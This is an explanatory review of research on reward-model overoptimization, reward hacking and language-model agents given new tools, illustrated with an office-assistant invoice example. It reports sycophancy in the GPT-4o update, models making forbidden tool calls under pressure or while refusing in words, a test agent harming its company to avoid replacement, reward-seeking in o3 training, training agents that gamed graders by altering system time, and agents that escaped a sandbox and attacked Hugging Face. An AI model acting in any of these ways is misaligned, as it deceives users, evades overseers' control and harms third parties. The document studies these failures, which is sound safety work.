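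The cautious agent's average measured reward fell from 166 to 1.23. Singha describes this drop as intentional, because the traps supplied most of the standard agent's reward. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom reached it. The agent may have avoided the traps partly by not pursuing the goal.

The method also assumes that the critics disagree more when their errors are larger. If all five learned from the same archive that settling a matter quickly is good, they might all make the same mistake about the payment and so agree. With U at 0.2, the payment's adjusted score would be 2.5, and the assistant would pay.

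The adjustment also makes an action with a negative score look better when the critics disagree about it. For example, dividing −3.0 by 1 + 2 gives −1.0. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the adjusted score only when the average score is positive.

### Repairing the score with comparisons

The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues uses comparisons to look for the errors directly. It leaves the flawed proxy in place and trains a network g to add a correction:

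new reward = proxy reward + g

More than one choice of g can correct a pair that the proxy ranked wrongly. Suppose the proxy gives 3.0 to immediate payment and 2.0 to asking the manager, and a person prefers asking. Raising the score for asking to 4.0 would fix this pair, but payment would still rank above forwarding the email to accounts, which the staff also prefer to payment. Lowering the score for payment could fix both pairs, which is why the method favors lowering scores. Where the proxy's ranking already matches people's preferences, the method keeps g close to zero.

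This method works best when the proxy's mistakes are overestimates, as in most known cases of reward hacking. To allow for other mistakes, the method gradually weakens both preferences as more comparisons arrive.

The method matched or beat every alternative on the benchmarks from Pan and colleagues. The comparisons came from a formula that used the true reward, with some random errors, rather than from people. Real staff would have to recognize a policy's bad behavior themselves, which is easy when a car is parked on a ramp and harder when a fake invoice looks genuine.

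## Experiments on the reward models used to train language models

When a small agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the score or in how the agent used it. This is easier with language models, because researchers can give a reward model any text and see the score. They can also control how extensively they search for high-scoring text. Most of these experiments therefore test what happens when an agent searches better, and they provide much less evidence about what happens when it gains new tools.

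### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the "gold" standard of quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then searched for replies that a small model scored highly and used the gold model to check whether the replies had improved.

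They tried both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Both times, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

To measure the amount of search, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The improvement in the gold score followed two formulas:

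best-of-n sampling: improvement = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: improvement = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the losses from too much searching. Each method has its own values of α and β. The table shows best-of-n sampling with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from | d | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
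| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few replies, and the decline is gradual. Under the formulas, best-of-n sampling loses all its gain at twice the distance where the gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

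Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, while training on the same ones four times brought no improvement.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because its replies were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks often exploited flaws that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

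Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep preferring longer answers long after added length stops helping.

The experiment can't detect mistakes in the labels. If human raters prefer an answer that only looks right, a gold model trained on their choices will probably prefer it too.

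### Does the score always turn down?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much search a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory gives a ceiling:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the spread in the quality of replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The ceiling depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows, so with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. A developer who wants to double the useful amount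 of search has to roughly square the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this on 128 prompts that were not in the reward models' training data. The best gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no random errors. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fit almost as well. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing replies, and did not test reinforcement learning.

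Their theory assumes that the quality of each reply is unrelated to the quality of any other, so it leaves out the extrapolation that causes problems when an agent gains new tools. In this theory, an ideal reward model gives an average score to a reply it has no information about. The reward model in the invoice example instead gave its highest score to an unfamiliar payment.

In some recent tests, more search rarely did harm. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-N sampling depends only on how a reward model ranks replies, and mostly on the very top of the ranking. With 64 replies, the chosen reply has a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of the policy's replies by reward. If average true quality never falls further up the ranking, choosing from more replies can't make the result worse.

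Researchers examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task whose answers they could check for correctness. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all involved writing code. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when it saw both question and answer.

The first of these tests had only 32 replies per prompt. If a reward model badly overrates one reply in 10,000, a set of 32 replies will include such a reply about 0.3% of the time, compared with 63% for a set of 10,000. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a curve will keep rising beyond the number of replies tested. Their results are compatible with the earlier declines, which may begin only with more replies per prompt.

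The curve can also take other shapes. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues found conditions under which true quality rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The article also describes a search over prompts instead of replies. One prompt change raised the match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

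Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models with rubric scores and tested them on questions unlike those in training. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

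### Scoring every possible one-word answer

These curves show average quality, which could fall because replies become slightly too long or because they become bizarre. Scoring every option with a reward model shows which ones it rates highest.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and tried every *token* in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, and they include words, word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Models based on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000.

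The top-ranked answer was "LOVE" for a small Gemma-based model and "freedom" for a Llama-based one from the same developer. Both are reasonable, although each model could have ranked any of more than 100,000 fragments of text first, and no rater had judged those fragments as answers to this question.

The Gemma-based model placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012, near the top of its ranking. It put violent crimes and slurs at the bottom, while the Llama-based model mostly put fragments of code there. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, perhaps because those words often appear in training examples that raters rejected. A search for the highest score would never return these words, but a policy trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

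There are too many longer answers to test them all, so the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps one token for another to raise the score. With the small Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.56. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.45, the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it. By the pairwise formula, the model predicts a 99% chance that a person would prefer this answer to "LOVE". When the question no longer asked for one word, one top-scoring answer ended, "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

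These answers resemble an extreme strategy in that they are unlike anything people write, yet the reward model scores them very highly. They are milder in that they are harmless and still roughly on topic. The search could change any token, whereas a policy that starts from ordinary writing would rarely produce such text. This may be why Kwa and colleagues found that even the highest-scoring text they could discover would barely raise a policy's average score.

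Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings of over 7,000 items with those of more than 12,000 visitors to a website that asks people which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model's ranking matched the visitors' ranking on about 64% of pairs, and two reward models matched each other on about 78%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, which the models placed around 320th on average.

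The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a slightly different question, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that a reward model is wrong. The disagreements between reward models are more informative, because all ten did well on a standard benchmark but still differed on what to put first on a new list.

### Where the unlearned preferences come from

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this disagreement. A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of its leanings. On 27 versions of the question that asked about something good, such as the greatest thing ever, reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern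 reversed on 27 other versions that asked about something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The underlying language models already showed the same differences before they became reward models.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It mostly closed with about 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another developer had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because its training method preserves more of the original language model.

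Comparisons of ordinary chatbot replies presumably contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model's preference between them comes from the original language model. Similarly, if no comparison covered bank payments, a reward model's score for one would depend heavily on what the language model had learned from its original training text.

This is partly good news, because human writing contains a great deal about fraud, debt and permission, and a critic that learns only from its own rewards lacks this knowledge. The result supports the commenters on simonskade's post who expected a learned score to inherit human concepts. But it also means that two companies could collect identical judgments and get reward models that rank a new option differently.

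### Harder problems and conflicting standards

Reward models can be useful on problems harder than any they trained on. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to the easier problems in a mathematics benchmark, then used them to judge solutions to the harder ones. When a reward model helped choose among 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter language model solved 52.5% of a test set that included the hardest problems. In mathematics, at least, this fits Millidge's argument that judging is easier than doing.

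Clymer, Baker and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Generalization Analogies* (2023). They built 69 pairs of training and test sets that differed in important ways. By default, the reward models favored replies that resembled typical internet text, rather than learning to judge whether a reply followed its instructions. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behavior that had accompanied it in training.

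One study made the mathematics problems harder but kept the standard for judging them the same, since each step still has to follow from the last. Clymer and colleagues' tests separated standards that had agreed in training, just as "settle the matter" and "settle the matter with the manager's authority" agree until the office assistant can pay. A new tool can cause either kind of change. If a reward model has learned to check for permission, judging a larger payment may be like judging a harder problem. If it has learned only to recognize when senders are satisfied, training on larger payments won't help unless the examples also show what happens when nobody gave permission.

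*RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers to a new prompt. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Gui and colleagues describe another test, PRM-BiasBench, in which researchers corrupted steps in written reasoning. The corrupted steps could still get high scores if they read fluently.

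Gui and colleagues also changed a reward model's input without changing the answers it judged. When they removed the question and showed only the answer, one reward model chose correctly most often when it had 4 mathematics answers to choose from. With 256 answers, its share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower. The clear decline disappeared after a small change in format, in which they kept the question's usual place in the input and marked the question as missing.

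All of these tests score written text, not the results of actions such as bank transfers.

### Which remedies work best

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The models were small, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models.

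In the first round, the gold score collapsed when training moved the policy far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest ones gave the reward model no more data than in the first round but still helped considerably, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

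The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, their formula gives an extra improvement of βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

The starting point for each new policy also matters. Returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable choice. Training that continued from the latest policy often failed to undo earlier overoptimization, even with a newer reward model. An office that discovers a flaw in its assistant's training might therefore do better to retrain from an earlier version than to correct the current one.

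A second remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same reply. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores had no significant benefit over using the latest reward model alone. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, because a reply then needs a high score from every model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that cautious scoring of this kind almost eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n sampling. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the lowest-score method improved a lot with larger reward models, and by the fourth round it came close to the results of combining all the comparisons.

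An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such mistakes in ensembles of reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in later training, but even the better ones didn't eliminate reward hacking. The Llama and Gemma results suggest that separate pretraining helps partly because reward models that start from the same language model inherit the same leanings.

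The third remedy, a penalty for straying from the original policy, has weaker support. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early, and replies at any given distance from the original policy were no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose tests included a language model trained on human preferences, found that chi-squared divergence penalties often gave a higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the chosen strength.

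Of these remedies, only new comparisons add information about new options. An ensemble or a penalty can make an assistant hesitate before its first bank payment, but neither provides information about which payments the manager would approve. The experiments with new comparisons used a gold model that could label anything immediately. People take longer, and someone has to notice that the assistant has begun to do something new.

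### The GPT-4o rollback

Changing a reward signal can make a commercial model behave worse, as an update to GPT-4o showed. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, when GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version three days later.

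In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

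Changing the weights of the signals can reverse a ranking even if every individual score stays the same, so a developer who checked each signal separately would miss the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest reply 2.0 and a flattering one 1.0, while the button signal gives them 1.0 and 2.5. If the button signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 2.3 to 1.75. Above a weight of two-thirds, the flattering reply wins, and at a weight of 1 the totals are 3.5 for the flattering reply and 3.0 for the honest one.

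OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. The automated test results looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The trial also relied on users' reactions, so if users enjoy flattery, it would tend to have the same bias as the new reward signal.

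*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) classifies sycophancy as exploiting surface features that tend to earn approval. The behavior that led to the rollback fits that description. The buttons may have measured users' immediate approval accurately, but that approval was only a proxy for what helped them.

The case is weaker evidence about which reward signal was responsible. The feedback buttons probably contributed, but this has not been proven, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that separated their effects. The update also gave GPT-4o no new kind of action. It could already flatter people, and the new training made it do so more often. The case shows that changing the reward can make a model choose a familiar option too often, but it isn't direct evidence of how an unchanged reward model would rank an unfamiliar one.

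## Tests and incidents with language-model agents given new tools

Once training ends, a language-model agent usually acts without consulting a reward model, so a test shows what its policy does and only indirectly what it prefers. Suppose the office assistant pays a fraudulent invoice in its first week with access to the bank account. The bank statement would look the same whether the assistant ranks settling a matter above having authorization, has a habit of finishing whatever arrives in the inbox because training rewarded finished tasks, or wrongly believed that the manager had approved the payment.

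Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart by asking the agent what it thinks the rules are, changing one detail of the situation to see whether the behavior changes, or checking what training rewarded.

### Simulated dangerous powers

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 language models fake tools that stood in for powers the models lacked, in areas such as hacking, dangerous biology and self-copying. In each of 979 scenarios, a model had a task, a safe tool for it and a harmful tool that would also work. Its instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received up to 12 messages, each adding pressure, such as a closer deadline or a more senior sender.

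Before any pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the last message the average was 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Misreading the rules explains very little of this, because when the researchers asked, the models answered more than 99% of the time that the harmful tool was not allowed.

The rise in failures under pressure may partly reflect extra chances to fail. A scenario counts as a failure if the model uses the harmful tool at any stage, and the runs with pressure had 13 stages instead of one. GPT-4o failed 4.7% of the time without pressure. If it had the same 4.7% chance of failing at every stage, it would fail in 1 − 0.953^13 = 46.5% of scenarios, and it actually failed in 46.1%. The extra chances alone may therefore explain GPT-4o's rise. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation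 gives 39%, but the model failed in 77.8% of scenarios, so the pressure or the repeated errors must have contributed.

The safe tool never worked, so a model could finish the job only by breaking the rule. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model would fail the job rather than use a forbidden tool. It gives little evidence of how often a model would choose the harmful tool if the safe one worked.

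In a second comparison, the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. The average failure rate rose to 64.2%, and for OpenAI's o4-mini it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The models' caution evidently depended in part on alarming words, which a tool name like "pay invoice" does not contain. One would expect this if harmful requests in training usually contained such words, since a policy that reacted to the words would then earn the same reward as one that weighed the consequences.

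General ability had almost no correlation with harmful choices across the 12 models (0.10). The models came from different companies with different safety training, which could hide an effect of ability. By contrast, Pan and colleagues varied network size while keeping the proxy the same, and often found that larger networks did more damage.

### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters behaved with and without tools, a comparison that *PropensityBench* does not make. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, one for an ordinary chat and others for a model with tools such as wire transfers or patient records. They then used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval.

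The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompts, the models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused, depending on the model. A model with tools can still refuse in words, so every old option remained available. In the terms of the first section, a new option became an unacceptable top choice.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused | Of those, unsafe call with tools |
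|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so the low rate is not very reassuring.

The tool versions also named particular tools and asked the model to use them, so the tools themselves were not the only change between versions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides a partial check on whether this wording matters. It tested six leading models of early 2026, mostly on attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Half of the prompts named a tool and half described only the goal. For five of the six models, this difference had no significant effect on forbidden tool calls.

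Cartagena and Teixeira also found that all six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check first that an action was authorized. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals accompanied a forbidden call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open models, where 33.6% of harmful calls came with a refusal in the same turn.

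Some of these refusals may be late corrections. A model might fetch a file, notice that it contains private records and decline to pass them on. That is better than handing them over, but refusing late does not undo actions already taken, such as a payment to a stranger.

With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude protected people mostly by avoiding the new option, as a pessimistic critic would, and made no tool call at all in 74% of conversations. When they made at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules in only 11% to 24% of conversations.

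In one conversation, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to go along. It made the forbidden calls anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper. The controls did stop the calls in that run. Claude may have misjudged who was responsible for checking, but its stated reason may not have been the real one.

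To look for a cause inside the models, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". Activity along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run had the weaker activity 76% to 86% of the time.

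The researchers then restored the signal to its level in chat. Depending on the model, this prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The weaker signal therefore partly explains the unsafe calls, but strengthening it did not enable the models to distinguish proper transfers from improper ones.

### Does training in one setting carry over to another?

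Developers can't train an agent on every tool it will ever have, so they depend on good behavior carrying over to new ones. Three studies from 2026 help explain why results so far have been mixed.

OpenAI studied *midtraining*, an extra stage of training on documents between training on general text and training on behavior. The study used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, another on as many about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

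The copies finished in the expected order only on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In most of the chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the documents probably did not instill a preference. OpenAI suggests that the documents may only have made alignment more prominent.

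Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combined training on documents with training on examples of behavior. In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents, then on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

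The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, just as the comparisons in the invoice example fit both "settle the matter" and "settle the matter with the manager's authority". The model's earlier training text determined which value it applied in new situations. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that reward models inherit such leanings by accident, and this experiment shows that developers can also instill them deliberately.

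Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that another system may soon replace it and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. They wrote a specification explaining why fear of replacement is a poor guide to action, then trained models on documents about the specification and afterward on single exchanges that followed it. Harmful behavior fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on exchanges with written reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14%.

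This study is the closest of the three to the case of an assistant with new tools, because the training used short conversations and the test used long tasks with tools. However, the specification addressed the same temptation that the test presented, so the test did not involve a new kind of choice.

The researchers also compared specifications that shared the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules instead, making it about as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. Models trained on only the five rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, this happened 20% of the time with only the five rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

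Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of training that directly rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. Compared with a model given the same amount of training without this material, theirs did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful behavior by agents. Training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health, so the carryover from health conversations described earlier also occurred in the other direction.

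The new model was also harder to push into bad behavior with hostile prompts. It resisted harmful retraining better than a comparison model, but that model had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not have come from the traits.

| Study | What the model learned from | Training after that | Result in the least similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stories about AIs | Much reinforcement learning, none of it on safety | No significant difference on agent tasks |
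| Li and colleagues | Documents about a specification, then examples | None | Harmful acts by an email agent fell to 5% and 7% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for good conduct in conversations | None | Better on most of 53 varied evaluations |

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI never followed its documents with examples of good conduct, and Li and colleagues found that documents alone achieved far less than documents and examples together. In the later study, the models not only read about principles but also practiced acting on them. Including reasons does not explain the difference, because OpenAI's stories also gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the bad option.

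The order of training may matter as much. OpenAI's copies went through a long stage of reinforcement learning after reading the documents, and during that stage their scores improved on nearly all the chat tests, whatever they had read. Li and colleagues tested their models without such a stage, so the large effect they found might shrink in a model that went through one. With enough examples that included written reasoning, one of their models did almost as well without the documents. Nobody has yet run all three methods on the same model with the same tests to find out which difference matters most.

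### When training on one task ruins another

Training can also make a failure worse while good training results hide it. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which this happens reliably.

The researchers first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they carry the label A and refuses if they carry the label B. "Bob" does the reverse. The model learned to pick each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on label B fell from 40% to 0%. The model had stopped answering as Bob rather than lost knowledge, since the questions were identical apart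 from the label. Larger models, including Gemma 3 27B, showed the same pattern.

A simplified model explains the result. Suppose a language model follows policy i with weight w_i, and that policy earns an average reward r_i in training. Reinforcement learning then pushes each policy up or down by

push = w_i × (r_i − average reward of the whole mixture)

If Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on label A while Bob earns 0, the average is 0.3. The push is then +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob, so with enough training Bob's weight approaches zero. The formula does not include behavior on label B.

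The formula also applies when two policies earn the same reward. Suppose an office assistant follows "settle the matter" 50% of the time and "settle the matter with the manager's authority" 20% of the time, and both earn 0.6. The other 30% of the time, it does something useless that earns 0. The average reward is 0.42, so the pushes are 0.09 and 0.036. Training widens the more common policy's lead, even though both earn the same reward, until the useless behavior is gone.

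Another experiment bears on retraining an agent whenever its situation changes. The researchers gave tasks dates from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks dated 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on the 2027 tasks. An agent like this would always look fine when tested on the tools its developers had just trained it to use.

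The experiment shows that reward on the training tasks can rise steadily while behavior elsewhere collapses. Because the researchers deliberately put the two characters into the model, it can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

### Agents that act on what the grader rewards

simonskade raised the possibility that a critic might learn to track reward itself. The equivalent in a policy is *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions according to what one believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure it.

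Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks with opposite claims. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing a program loop and a developer that prefers another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first way. As a hypothetical example, if the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the model ignored both the grader and the developer, the gap would be zero. Without the conflict between their preferences, a model that followed the grader might have done so because it assumed that everyone wanted the same thing.

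The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, a model has to promise not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

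Checks on other models support the measure. One model's gap rose from 33 to 86 points after training that encouraged reward hacking. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and the measure correctly identified the favored party on short programming tasks.

A reward-seeking agent can change its behavior without changing its preferences. For example, an assistant might ask its manager about invoices because it expects credit for asking. If a new tool gave it reason to think that only finished payments earned credit, it could start paying strangers while still preferring the same thing, credit. The o3 result comes from unfinished versions of one model, and the method does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

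### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, many of them found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary of the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%.

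The agents discovered most of their new options themselves, as humans invented theirs in Byrnes's account of evolution. Their assigned tools did not include internet access or help from one another.

The episode lasted so long because the agents misunderstood how they would be scored. Within about four hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, OpenAI's setup included no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, which led them to attack Hugging Face. Had they known there was no check, they would still have cheated, but they could have submitted the answers and stopped without attacking Hugging Face.

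The misreading doesn't explain why the agents were willing to attack. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined anyway.

Few signs suggest that the agents had come to value breaking into computers for its own sake. The reason they gave most often was to learn about the scorer. One of the main organizers seemed to lose interest in the attack when it found no connection to its task. Its record ends soon afterward, though, so it may only have stopped running. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

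Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR describes a general inclination to help peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. At least one agent, however, called off an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the best evidence for a learned habit. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website that had no way to set one. The agent discovered that it had more control over the computer than anyone intended, used it to change the time, and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and also received a positive reward.

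This is reward hacking as the first section defines it, because the scoring rewarded the behavior. OpenAI's review found that the research model probed its surroundings in this way more often over part of its training. An agent that had learned to look for another way in whenever the intended way failed could attack Hugging Face without a new preference, once it had a task it couldn't solve and a wider choice of ways around it.

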